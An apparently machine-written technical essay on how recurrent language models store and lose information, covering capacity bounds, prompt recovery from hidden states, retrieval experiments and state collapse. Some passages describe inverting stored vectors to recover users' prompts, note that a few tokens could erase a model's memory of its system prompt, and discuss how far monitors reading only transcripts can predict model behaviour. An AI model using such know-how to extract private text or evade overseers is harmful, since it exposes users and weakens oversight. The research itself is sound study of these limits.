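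Adding memory later doesn't undo a collision. If F(x) = F(x′) for two texts x and x′, the states remain identical after a million blank cells are added to each, so no later program can tell the texts apart. Wu (2026), in *Representational Acquisition Under Bounded Resources*, uses similar reasoning to show that a memory needs at least 2ᴺ possible states to return N independent bits without error. If two different bit strings shared a state, a program reading that state would have to return both 0 and 1 for any bit where the strings differ.

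### Counting states

One recurrent head of Kimi K3 has a 128 × 128 state. At 16 bits per number, that is 262,144 bits, so the head can be in at most 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴ different states. With a vocabulary of 160,000, there are 160,000ⁿ possible texts of n tokens. Each can have its own state only if

160,000ⁿ ≤ 2²⁶²¹⁴⁴, which gives n ≤ 262,144 / 17.29 ≈ 15,163

Above that length, some different texts must produce the same state, whatever the model's weights are. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by 160,000, while the number of possible states stays the same.

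But Kimi K3 has 96 such heads in each recurrent layer. By the same count, a single layer has room for about 1.46 million arbitrary tokens, more than the longest text the model accepts. Counting alone therefore does not show that the model's full recurrent state loses any information.

According to *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026), a transformer with numerical precision ε can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) distinct sequences from prompts of m tokens, where d is the number of entries in each token's vector and r bounds the vector's magnitude. This limit grows with m because each prompt token adds its own vector. The limit for a fixed-size recurrent state does not grow with m.

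### Why real text needs less room, and why models use less

The count of 15,163 tokens assumes that any token can follow any other. Real text is more predictable, so a compressor can encode a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability a predictor gave it. *State space models can express n-gram languages* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy language in which "go back to" is followed by "sleep" or "bed" with equal probability. Recording which of the two words came next takes one bit instead of 17.3. If the compressor averaged three bits per token, 262,144 bits would hold about 87,000 tokens of typical text, although unusual passages would need more bits per token.

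Imperfect recall also takes less room. For N independent yes-or-no facts, each returned with error rate v, Wu derives the bound

memory in bits ≥ N(1 − h(v)), where h(v) = −v log₂ v − (1 − v) log₂(1 − v)

At an error rate of 11 per cent, h(v) is almost exactly one half. The bound then allows one head to return up to about 524,000 facts, twice as many as without error. If the facts are correlated, the number can be higher because one stored fact may answer several questions.

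How much room the state needs also depends on whether old facts have to remain available. Wu points out that a single bit is enough for an unlimited series of yes-or-no facts if each replaces the last. Likewise, a state that only has to give Zhang San's current city needs room for one city, however often he moves, but a state that has to list every city he has lived in needs more room with each move.

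Trained models probably store much less than the counting bound allows, because the bound treats every digit of every number as usable. A layer reads its state S only through products of the form Sq. Since S has 128 columns, there can be at most 128 linearly independent keys, so the layer can retrieve at most 128 arbitrary values exactly. If each value only has to identify one token, that is about 2,200 bits, less than one per cent of the 262,144-bit bound. A layer can store more key-value pairs if some crosstalk between them is acceptable and each output is matched to the nearest token, but some answers will then be wrong. Training also rewards next-token prediction, so it doesn't encourage the model to keep details that don't help with that.

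Wu gives an extreme example of the difference between storing information and being able to read it. A 24-bit memory can store 24 independent facts. But if a reader must be able to say whether every fact in any chosen group is true, and can look at only one bit of memory per question, the memory needs 16,777,215 bits, because each possible group needs its own stored answer. If the reader can look at two bits per question, the memory still needs at least 5,793 bits.

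### Exact loss and practical loss

A state of one number is enough to separate what a formula loses from what a machine loses. Let each token x be 0 or 1, start from s₀ = 0, and update by

sₜ = sₜ₋₁/2 + xₜ

The text 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the states 1, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.625. Written in binary, 1.625 is 1.101, which is the text backwards. We can decode it from the last state alone. The older tokens together contribute less than 1, so the newest token was 1 exactly when the state is at least 1. Subtracting that token and doubling the result gives the previous state, and the procedure repeats. For texts of a given length the mapping is therefore injective. (The length matters, because the texts "1" and "0, 1" both end at s = 1.)

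If the machine keeps only eight binary places and cuts off the rest after each step, each halving shifts the digits one place to the right and the last one is lost. The state then has nine digits, which record the newest token and the eight before it, but nothing older. There are 1,048,576 texts of 20 tokens but only 512 possible states, so 2,048 texts share each state. The update formula is the same as before, so the loss comes entirely from the limited precision of the stored number.

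A slower decay keeps the contributions of old tokens large for longer, but the contributions overlap. If the decay factor is λ instead of one half, and λ is the positive solution of λ + λ² = 1 (about 0.618), then the texts 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 both end at s = 1, even in exact arithmetic. Two different texts of the same length end at the same state only if λ solves a polynomial equation with coefficients −1, 0 and 1. For any maximum length, there are finitely many such equations, each with finitely many solutions, so a λ drawn at random from an interval avoids all these solutions with probability 1.

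However, the states can be extremely close together. With λ = 0.9, all 2⁵⁰ texts of 50 tokens have states between 0 and 10, so at least two states differ by less than 10⁻¹⁴, a difference that a 16-bit number cannot represent.

When a state has many numbers and a fixed update matrix, the matrix's eigenvalues play the role of λ. Nandakumar and colleagues use them to control how many recent words affect the output. If all the eigenvalues are zero and the state has n numbers, an input disappears from the state within n steps, even in exact arithmetic.

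Qureshi found a similar gap between exact and practical requirements when converting old states for an updated model. For one linear model with four numbers in its state, second-order conversion required eight extra numbers in theory. But for histories of 12 inputs and a limited range of updates, one extra number kept the error below 10⁻⁴, and five kept it below 10⁻⁸.

### The proof that transformers are injective

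The argument about λ also works with billions of weights in place of one decay factor. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) use it to prove that transformers map different prompts to different vectors, with probability 1 over the random choice of starting weights. Each vector is the residual stream at the last token position after the final layer.

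The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the standard design for language models, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length.
- Every component is real-analytic, an especially strong form of smoothness that covers exponentials, softmax and common activation functions such as GELU.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
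- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Each step may use any batch of data.

The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' last vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. Finding one setting of the weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's vector through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can put almost all its attention on the first position where they differ and copy that token's value. Random starting weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability 1. The same holds for all pairs at once because there are only finitely many prompts.

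With probability 1, the trained weights also avoid the set where prompts collide. The paper shows this by proving that a gradient step is a real-analytic map that, outside a set of measure zero, does not shrink a region of weights with positive volume to zero volume. An engineer can still create a collision deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer from Meta, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, far above their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared all the results. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model for two small transformers, again without a collision. These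 searches cover a negligible share of possible prompts and cannot establish injectivity by themselves.

### Recovering the text from its vectors

An injective mapping can be inverted in principle, but computing the inverse may take far too long. Nikolaou and colleagues make inversion practical with an algorithm called SIPIT, which uses the vectors from one layer at every token position. Starting at the first position, it tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, adds that token to the recovered text, and moves to the next position. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size V, this takes at most T × V trials, compared with Vᵀ for trying whole texts. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

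SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SIPIT tolerates errors in the vectors as long as each error is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tested a second method. They adjusted an artificial token vector by gradient descent until GPT-2 produced the observed output, then looked for the nearest real token. The method exactly recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts when it checked up to 2,000 nearby tokens per position, and 97.5 per cent when it checked up to 10,000 and ran twice as many optimisation steps. Most of the errors involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison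 and was at least 27 times faster.

Both methods use a separate vector for every position. A server running a recurrent model usually keeps only the latest state and a few snapshots, so neither method applies directly. If the server logged the state after every token, trying candidates one at a time could work for a recurrent model too. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from a single final vector to future work, even for transformers.

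They also argue that stored internal vectors deserve the same data protection as the prompts. For a recurrent state, this argument is strongest when the text is short enough to fit easily in the state, but a state that has lost the exact words may still reveal personal facts.

### Whether the proof carries over to recurrent layers

No one appears to have published a proof of this kind for Mamba, RWKV or DeltaNet, but part of the transformer argument would probably carry over. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) proves that for a finite set of prompts, either some pair collides under every setting of a transformer's weights, or almost every setting separates all pairs. This step relies only on the network being real-analytic in its weights. Recurrent updates built from sums, products and exponentials are also real-analytic in their weights, provided their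 gates contain no hard cut-offs.

The next step is to find a setting that gives every text a different state, and extending the halving state suggests one. If the tokens are numbered from 1 to V and the decay is 1/(V + 1), the state's digits in base V + 1 are the token numbers in reverse order. Texts of different lengths also get different states because no token has the number 0. A Mamba layer can compute this state if its gate ignores the input. A complete proof would still have to carry the number through normalisation and the other layers, and show that training avoids weights that give two texts the same state.

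Some recurrent designs have collisions that no choice of weights can remove. One example is a DeltaNet with write strength β fixed at 1, keys of length 1, no decay and no filter that blends neighbouring tokens. If the same token arrives twice in a row, the second write changes nothing because the state already returns the right value. Higher layers then receive the same input twice, so their states don't change either. The texts A, A, B and A, B, B therefore end in the same state whatever the weights. This argument no longer applies when β comes from a sigmoid, a smooth function that approaches 1 without reaching it, but the two states may still be very close.

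### What injectivity means on a real machine

The proof treats weights as real numbers, but von Strauss points out that the possible weights on a computer form a finite grid. A set of measure zero can contain every point of the grid, so "almost surely" guarantees nothing about a particular model. The proof that training preserves injectivity also doesn't cover low-precision training or hard limits on weights or gradients.

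The real-number result cannot hold on hardware for long texts, because there are more possible texts than possible vectors. The last vector of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is enough to distinguish arbitrary texts of at most about 3,860 tokens. The model accepts texts more than thirty times as long, so some of those must share a last vector. The model can still distinguish them using its key-value cache, which a purely recurrent model lacks.

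Von Strauss also shows how much rounding a given set of prompts can tolerate. Let m be the smallest distance between any two of their vectors, and d the number of entries in each vector. Changing each vector by less than m/2 cannot make two of them equal. If a machine rounds every entry to a grid with spacing δ, all the vectors remain distinct as long as

δ < m/√d

For the closest pair that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, m = 0.62 and √d = 64, so any spacing below about 0.0097 is safe. This is a sufficient condition, so coarser rounding may also be harmless. The 0.0097 limit covers only the tested prompts, and an untested pair could be much closer.

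Von Strauss tested Llama and Qwen transformers and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding the activations to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights. These results are compatible because coarse weights can still produce finely graded activation vectors, whereas rounding the activations themselves can make nearby vectors identical.

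### The memory function

Injectivity gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes a reader that can use arbitrarily small differences. The memory function measures how well a simple reader can reconstruct the input from k steps ago. Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, apply it to S4, a predecessor of Mamba with fixed decay. They feed in random numbers u between −1 and 1 and choose the weighted sum w·sₜ of the state's entries that best matches the old input:

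M(k) = 1 − min over w of ⟨(w·sₜ − uₜ₋ₖ)²⟩ / ⟨u²⟩

The angle brackets stand for an average over time. M(k) is 1 if the weighted sum recovers the input perfectly, and 0 if it does no better than always guessing zero. The sum of M(k) over all k cannot exceed N, the number of entries in the state. A longer memory therefore has to be less accurate at some values of k.

For a state of one number with decay λ, the formula reduces to M(k) = (1 − λ²)λ²ᵏ, which makes the trade-off visible:

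| Steps back (k) | M(k) with λ = 0.5 | M(k) with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.0007 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.0000007 | 0.023 |
| Sum over all k | 1 | 1 |

The first column describes the halving state. If its inputs were random choices of −1 and 1, the values of M(k) would be the same, yet a digit-by-digit decoder with unlimited precision could recover every input exactly. A decoder limited to weighted sums could use almost none of the information about older inputs. Recurrent layers also read their states through weighted sums, so the memory function is a more realistic guide than injectivity to what they can use.

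Guan and colleagues calculated the function for small linear systems with states of 32 numbers and five sets of decay factors. Two standard starting choices for S4-type models gave longer and stronger memory than random or evenly spaced factors. The sums, which measure usable memory, differed between the sets and fell short of the theoretical maximum of 32. The paper attributes this to differences in how many independent signals each state contains in practice.

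In their analysis, the memory function also determines how strongly an old input affects the gradient during training. If M(k) starts near zero, training gets almost no signal from inputs k steps back, so they recommend starting with the longest possible memory, even if this reduces accuracy.

A Mamba layer has no single curve of this kind because its decay changes with every token. Text is also far from random, so a model can sometimes guess a missing word from its context. Measuring memory in trained language models therefore requires retrieval experiments with real or synthetic text.

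## What trained recurrent models forget

A retrieval experiment puts a known item into a text and asks the model for it later. These tests show what a trained model loses even when its state has ample room, while the counting bound covers only unavoidable loss. Large recurrent models did badly on the tests in 2024. More recent experiments suggest that the fixed size of the state explains only some of the failures, although researchers mostly blamed it at the time.

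### Copying and phonebooks

The simplest test of memory is to repeat a text word for word. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) used a counting argument to prove that a model with a fixed-size state must miscopy most random strings once the strings exceed the state's capacity by more than one bit. A transformer can avoid this limit by looking up each token in the original text. The paper's two-layer construction finds where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original and outputs the token that came next there. It fails only if the same run of tokens occurs twice.

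The paper also trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. Transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn strings of up to 300 letters. In another test, models trained on strings of at most 50 letters had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters, while the best transformer variant stayed nearly perfect up to 1,000. Mamba failed because it had learned a way of copying that worked only at the lengths it was trained on. A full state does not explain the failure, since 50 random letters contain only about 235 bits, far less than Mamba's state can represent.

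Models trained on ordinary text showed the same weakness. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. Mamba was slightly better at predicting the next token, but the smallest Pythia model tested (410 million parameters) copied passages of web text far more accurately than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Shuffling the words reduced accuracy for both, but more for Mamba, and the largest Mamba model copied no shuffled 300-token passage correctly. This would be expected if Mamba's memory relies on predictable text, because shuffled text is harder to compress.

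The paper's phonebook task is closer to ordinary use. The prompt is a list of random names and phone numbers, followed by a request for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model.

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA repeated the test with 8-billion-parameter models, all trained on the same 1.1 trillion tokens. The transformer answered almost perfectly up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts. Mamba and Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens, and training Mamba-2 on 3.5 trillion tokens did not fix this. The wrong answers usually had several correct digits in the correct places, which the paper calls "fuzzy memory", so the state had kept some information about each entry but not enough to reproduce it.

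Some apparent memory failures had another cause. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the transformer scored 46 per cent and Mamba-2 scored 29 per cent when the models saw five worked examples and had to answer with a letter. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the list of options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, the transformer scored 39 per cent and Mamba-2 scored 38 per cent. Mamba-2 therefore had the knowledge but had not learned to connect an answer's content to its letter. Longer training nearly closed the gap on lettered answers, but the phonebook gap remained.

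### What a state must keep when the question comes last

In the standard phonebook task, the model reads every entry before it learns which one it will be asked about. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, proved that with this order, the longest text from which a recurrent model can reliably retrieve any item grows at most in proportion to the size of its state in bits. Suppose one computer runs the model over the phonebook and sends only the final state to a second computer, which then feeds in the question. If the second computer can answer every possible question, the state must contain the whole phonebook.

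Writing out reasoning before the answer does not remove this limit. The second computer generates all its reasoning tokens from the state and the question, so no number of them can recover an entry that the state has lost.

The limit also applies to tasks that do not look like retrieval. One example is deciding whether a network of points and links is a tree, meaning that exactly one path joins any two points. Suppose a text describes two hubs and links each of many numbered points to one of them. The last link joins point k to point k + 1. The network is a tree exactly when these two points belong to different hubs, because otherwise the two halves stay separate. Since k appears only at the end, the model's state must already hold the hub of essentially every point.

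Wen and colleagues trained very small Mamba models and transformers on this problem with 16, 32 and 64 points. When the models wrote out their reasoning, Mamba's accuracy fell quickly as the number of points grew, and the transformers did better throughout. Both became almost perfect when they could write a search query and have a program append the matching piece of the input, because the search goes back to the text itself.

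### When the question comes first

If the prompt names the person before the phonebook begins, the model can ignore every other entry. It has to keep only one name and one number, and ten random digits amount to 33 bits. Waleffe and colleagues tried this order. Both Mamba models improved but still failed on phonebooks shorter than their training texts, so limited room in the state is a poor explanation for the failures.

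In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) looked for the cause in two Mamba-2 models. NVIDIA's model has 8 billion parameters and 56 layers, and Codestral-Mamba, a model for writing code, has 7.3 billion parameters and 64 layers. Each layer's state consists of 1,048,576 numbers in both models. The prompt gave the target name twice, listed the phonebook, and repeated the request at the end. They tested NVIDIA's model on up to 200 entries and Codestral-Mamba on up to 500, with 500 prompts at each length. Accuracy fell as the phonebook grew.

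The researchers then made a second version of each prompt with the word "target" in front of the right entry. This flag adds at most two tokens, and it adds no information because the prompt has already named the person. Yet it more than doubled the accuracy of NVIDIA's model on long phonebooks. Accuracy still declined with length, but much less. Mamba evidently makes better use of a marker next to the number than of a name several hundred tokens earlier.

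#### Whether the number reaches the state

A model could fail because it never stores the number properly, or because it stores the number but can't read it out. To find out which, Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the target's profession from each layer's state, both after the target entry and after later entries. The probes did better on flagged prompts at every stage of the network, and could identify the profession from much earlier layers. The failure therefore comes mainly from how the model writes to its state.

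The selection gate controls that writing. A good gate for this task would be large at the target's digits, so the layer writes them strongly, and small at all other digits, so it keeps what it has already stored. With the flag, the gates came closer to this pattern, and in earlier layers.

#### Changing the gates at ten tokens

A difference in gate values could be a side effect of something else that the flag changes. Yarden and colleagues tested this by patching, or copying internal numbers from one run of a model into another. They ran NVIDIA's model on both versions of a 150-entry phonebook and copied the gate values at the target's ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one. This raised accuracy on the unflagged prompts almost to the flagged level. Copying the gate values in the other direction lowered accuracy on the flagged prompts to the unflagged level.

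The researchers also multiplied the ten tokens' gates by a constant, using nothing from a flagged run. Accuracy was nearly perfect with large factors and close to zero with factors well below 1. This is strong evidence that the model didn't forget the number for lack of room, because a state of the same size could hold it almost every time once the layers wrote it strongly enough.

#### Relevance arrives late

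A layer computes its gate from the current token's residual stream, so the gate can respond to a digit's relevance only if earlier layers have already brought the target name forward and matched it to the entry. Yarden and colleagues trained probes to tell the target's last digit from the last digits of other entries. In flagged prompts, the probes could do this from the residual stream within one or two layers. In unflagged prompts, the separation took nearly ten layers to level off. Relevance became readable from the gates later still, gradually over roughly ten more layers.

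Meanwhile, the layers that matter most for storing the number had already processed it. The paper found them by copying flagged gates into layer 1 alone, then layers 1 and 2, and so on. Most of the gain came from the early and middle layers. Copying the whole residual-stream vector at the ten digits produced a similar curve, even though this also changes what a layer writes and how it reads. The gates therefore appear to be the main problem.

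In the first of these critical layers, a linear probe could already read relevance perfectly from the residual stream, but the gates barely reflected it. The gate is a linear function of the same vector, followed by a simple curve that keeps it positive, so suitable weights could in principle have picked up the signal. This suggests that training is partly responsible. Results from Jelassi and colleagues' small models also support this. After training specifically on a lookup task with the key at the front, on strings of at most 30 tokens, the models handled longer strings perfectly. Still, the number of layers needed to match a distant name to an entry may be due to the design, and Yarden and colleagues leave open how much training and design each contribute.

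The evidence covers two Mamba-2 models and an artificial task. No large Mamba-3 models were available to test, and DeltaNet layers control writing differently.

### What is left of the capacity explanation

Capacity still limits what a model can retrieve when the question comes last. Wen and colleagues' proof applies however good the gates are, because a gate can't prioritise an entry before the text has marked it as relevant.

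But the models fail long before that limit. Two hundred ten-digit numbers take about 6,600 bits, not counting the names, while the state of a single layer in NVIDIA's model holds over a million values. The size of the state therefore can't explain errors on 500-token phonebooks, even when the question comes last. Crosstalk between entries is a likelier cause. The gates affect crosstalk too, because every irrelevant entry that a layer writes strongly into the state adds noise and weakens older content. So a state that is too small and gates that write the wrong things are partly overlapping explanations.

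Because the gates are so strong, a short input could also erase a state. In the earlier example, a gate of 2 leaves a Mamba head with about 14 per cent of its old content, so five such tokens in a row would leave less than 0.005 per cent. A few words that produced large gates in many heads at once would erase most of what the state held about earlier text, including the system prompt, although the transcript would still contain it. This arithmetic shows only that the update rule allows such erasure. How easily real text can cause it depends on the trained weights.

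### Texts longer than the training texts

Recurrent models can process text of any length, but many break down when it is much longer than their training texts. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by hiding a five-digit passkey in a long text. Mamba-2 models trained on 8,000-token texts, except the smallest, almost always found the passkey in texts up to that length. Beyond 16,000 tokens, the models mostly failed wherever the passkey was, even though ordinary decay should remove only older passkeys. This breakdown, in which models lose even what they have just read, is known as state collapse.

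Chen and colleagues argue that the models forget too little. In one layer of a 370-million-parameter model, three of the first eight heads retained over 99.7 per cent of the first token's original strength after 8,000 tokens. Every read then picks up interference from thousands of old writes. Past the training length, the variance of some heads' states grew explosively, mostly because of a few channels with extreme values.

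Making the model forget more improved its predictions on long texts without any retraining, but made those on short texts somewhat worse. The researchers multiplied each decay factor by 0.9999 and each write by 0.75. The change in decay cuts old content to about 45 per cent of what would otherwise remain after 8,000 tokens, and to about 4 per cent after 32,000. Another method also reduced the damage by subtracting the decayed remains of an old state from the current one, which leaves only what the layer wrote since then.

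Training on short texts puts little pressure on a model to learn to forget. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on texts of 512 tokens, early versions handled longer texts reasonably well. With more training, recall improved within 512 tokens but worsened beyond that. The training length at which models began to forget properly rose in proportion to the size of the state, so a bigger state can make the problem worse if the training texts stay the same length. After further training on longer texts, the 370-million-parameter model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens. This is compatible with Wen and colleagues' limit, which concerns questions about any item in a text, because a passkey is a single short item that stands out from the surrounding text.

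*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) gives a broader explanation. During training, the state starts at zero and evolves for perhaps 2,000 tokens, so the model learns to predict only from the kinds of states that arise within that length. A longer text produces states unlike those in training. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the state's values was almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048.

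The paper measures the effect of old text by comparing the model's next-token probabilities after the full text with those after only the recent part, taking half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if the full text gives "yes" 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the recent part alone gives 0.9 and 0.1, the measure is 0.3. Models that broke down on long texts had high values even when the opening was thousands of tokens back, so the first tokens were still distorting predictions.

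To help models handle longer texts, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training them with the state initialised to the final state of an unrelated text instead of zero. After 500 such steps, about 0.1 per cent of the original training, models trained on 2,000-token texts could handle 128,000 tokens. The state's norm was larger than before at almost every position, so a large norm is not harmful in itself. The opening of the text also no longer had an outsized effect on later predictions.

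In both papers, longer training texts helped and more training on short ones hurt. Excess retention may be what usually pushes a state to values the model didn't encounter in training, in which case the two explanations describe the same failure. The success of such a short repair suggests that state collapse comes from how the models are trained rather than from the recurrence itself.

### States that use few of their dimensions

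A matrix with 256 columns can hold up to 256 independent directions, but trained models often concentrate their states in far fewer. The usual measure splits the matrix into independent directions and finds each one's share of the total energy, which is the sum of the squared entries. Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, counted how many directions held 95 per cent of the energy in each of the 192 heads of a 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet. The count was far below 256 in most heads and varied widely between them. Each write adds a multiple of the current key, so a state can't contain directions that the keys never cover.

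The rest of the state can still hold information. For example, the 2×2 state with rows (3, 2) and (1, 5) stores two values exactly, although about 87 per cent of its energy lies in one direction. If we keep only that direction, reading with k₁ returns about (1.3, 2.1) instead of (3, 1). The direction with the other 13 per cent is needed to tell the two values apart.

The compression experiments show a similar loss. Wan and colleagues restricted each head to a fixed set of directions chosen from typical keys, which cut the total state from 48 to 12 megabytes. Accuracy on a four-choice retrieval test fell from 70.5 to 60.4 per cent (chance is 25). Removing individual key channels to reach the same state size lowered it to 33.2 per cent. Even with the better method, the average score on three question-answering tasks fell from 41 to 32 per cent. Some of the loss comes from texts whose keys fall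 outside the chosen directions, which are the same for every text, but the weak directions evidently hold details that the model uses.

### Delta-rule states that grow without new input

The delta rule's correction ought to keep the state tidy. In Gated DeltaNet and KDA, the layer reads and removes old content along the same key k, so the correction can't enlarge the state. Gated DeltaNet-2 gives each key channel its own erase gate. It reads with a reweighted key, b⊙k, in which each number of k is multiplied by its gate, but still removes along k:

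S′ = S − S(b⊙k)kᵀ

*Stable Gated DeltaNet-2* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this mismatch can make erasing add content. For example, if the key is k = (0.6, 0.8) and the state's only row is (0.8, −0.6), the two are at right angles, so the ordinary delta rule reads zero and removes nothing. With erase gates b = (0.9, 0.1), the reweighted key is (0.54, 0.08) and the layer reads 0.384. Subtracting 0.384k leaves (0.57, −0.91), which is about 7 per cent longer than the original row. With these gates, one erase can lengthen a row by at most about 10 per cent.

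One such step is harmless, and repeating it does not cause runaway growth. But if the updates for different tokens line up, each can enlarge what the last one produced. At 10 per cent per token, a hundred aligned updates would multiply the state by more than 13,000. Decay counteracts this, but the paper proves that some permitted sequences of keys and gates make the state grow without limit, even after all writing to it has stopped.

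With training texts of 64,000 tokens, numerical overflow ended 3 of 8 pretraining runs and 4 of 8 runs that used only the later training stage. All five models that completed pretraining also completed the later stage. Zhang and colleagues replayed the text on which one run had failed and found that the state overflowed at token 52,736. When they replayed it with no writes after the first 64 tokens, the states of Gated DeltaNet and KDA shrank, while that of Gated DeltaNet-2 kept growing.

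Well before the overflow, nearly all the energy in the state had moved into a single direction. Such a state can hardly store two associations separately, so most of the earlier text is effectively lost while every number is still finite. The training loss showed little sign of the problem, so an overseer who watches only the loss could miss it. One run finished normally even though an entry in its state had exceeded 10³⁶.

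The proposed fix applies the square root of the erase gate to both copies of the key, so that reading and removal again use the same direction. Kimi K3's recurrent layers use KDA and do not have this fault.

### How far attention layers restore recall

A hybrid needs very few attention layers to recover details that its recurrent state stores imprecisely. Waleffe and colleagues built an 8-billion-parameter hybrid with 56 layers, of which 4 used attention, 24 were Mamba-2 layers and the rest were feed-forward. It scored an average of 2.65 percentage points higher than the transformer it was compared with across 12 standard tasks. After further training on long texts, a version made for 128,000 tokens answered phonebook questions perfectly even when the phonebook exceeded 150,000 tokens. Some questions that required combining several documents remained difficult.

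This matches a theoretical result by Wen and colleagues, who proved that adding one attention layer to a simple recurrent network is enough to solve the retrieval problems that the network can't solve alone. This is probably because retrieval depends on only a small part of a network. Yarden and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bick, Xing and Gu that traced retrieval to a few specialised heads, whose function recurrent layers perform less sharply.

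Wen and colleagues also tested natural text, using questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer with a Mamba model and a four-attention-layer hybrid, both trained to imitate it. All three could answer the 350 selected questions when given only the two relevant paragraphs. Adding as many as six other paragraphs in random order hurt Mamba most, and the hybrid did much better than Mamba. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, accuracy hardly changed for any model, so the difficulty was in finding the facts rather than in the length of the text.

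Results from 2026 are less clear-cut at very long lengths. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 1.6 billion parameters on 64,000-token texts, in one version with recurrent layers only and in another with one attention layer after every three recurrent ones. They tested both on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that involve finding, tracking and combining information. The scores for their stabilised design, out of 100, were:

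| Text length in tokens | Recurrent layers only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 17.4 | 31.7 |
| 64,000 | 16.3 | 18.7 |
| 128,000 | 11.6 | 8.8 |

The hybrid's advantage at 32,000 tokens was largest on a task that follows a value through a chain of variables, where it scored 31.9 against 3.3. At 128,000 tokens, twice the training length, the advantage disappeared, but the hybrid stayed slightly ahead, by 8.9 to 7.0, with a different method of stabilising the state. Each score comes from a single training run, and all are low, so the order at 128,000 tokens could easily change. NVIDIA's phonebook result shows that hybrids can do well at such lengths after suitable training. Attention layers keep the old entries available, but the model still has to learn to find the right one among 128,000.

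## Whether forgetting makes behaviour unpredictable from the transcript

Someone who has read a long transcript may expect the model to act on all of it, even though the model has lost part of it. Whether they can still predict the model's behaviour depends on what they have besides the transcript.

### Three predictors

Someone with the transcript, the weights and the starting state can rerun the model and compute the probability of every possible next token. Forgetting doesn't make these probabilities any more uncertain, because the rerun loses exactly the same information as the original run. They still can't predict the sampling program's random choices, and rounding may change the probabilities slightly.

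An outside analyst has the transcript and unlimited computing power, but no weights. Let S be the state, X the transcript and θ the weights together with the starting state. Since X and θ fix S,

H(S | X) = I(S; θ | X)

The analyst's uncertainty about the state therefore comes entirely from not knowing θ. Suppose two models are equally likely to have produced the transcript, and only one of them can retain a phone number across 10,000 tokens. The analyst lacks one bit of information, which a single test question would almost certainly supply. The equation also holds for a transformer if S stands for its key-value cache, so this kind of uncertainty is not specific to recurrent models.

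People who worry that a recurrent state contains hidden information are usually thinking of a reader who has only the text and limited computing power, such as a person checking a conversation or a small monitoring program.

### The argument that forgetting hides behaviour

The argument's first premise is that the model's output depends on what the state retained. This is true of a purely recurrent model because earlier tokens can affect the next one only through the state. In a hybrid model, they can also affect it through the attention cache.

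The next premise, that the text does not show what the state retained, is largely true for a reader. Few readers would guess, for instance, how much the redundant word "target" improved recall in Yarden and colleagues' phonebook experiments. But the text offers some clues, such as how far back the fact in question appears and any mistakes the model has already made.

From these premises it follows that a reader who assumes full memory will make errors. How much of the error comes from the assumption can be worked out in an example. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of phonebook questions correctly at some length, while the reader expects a correct answer with probability 0.99. Scoring each forecast by −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened, the reader's average loss is

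0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 6.64 ≈ 3.99 bits

A reader who knows the 40 per cent figure and forecasts 0.4 every time loses 0.97 bits. About three of the four bits therefore come from the false assumption, and a table of the model's accuracy at different lengths would remove them. The remaining 0.97 bits come from not knowing which questions the model will get wrong. To reduce this uncertainty, the reader needs to know something about the particular text and how the model processed it.

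Replay would supply this, which is the most direct reply to the argument. But it only helps people who have the weights.

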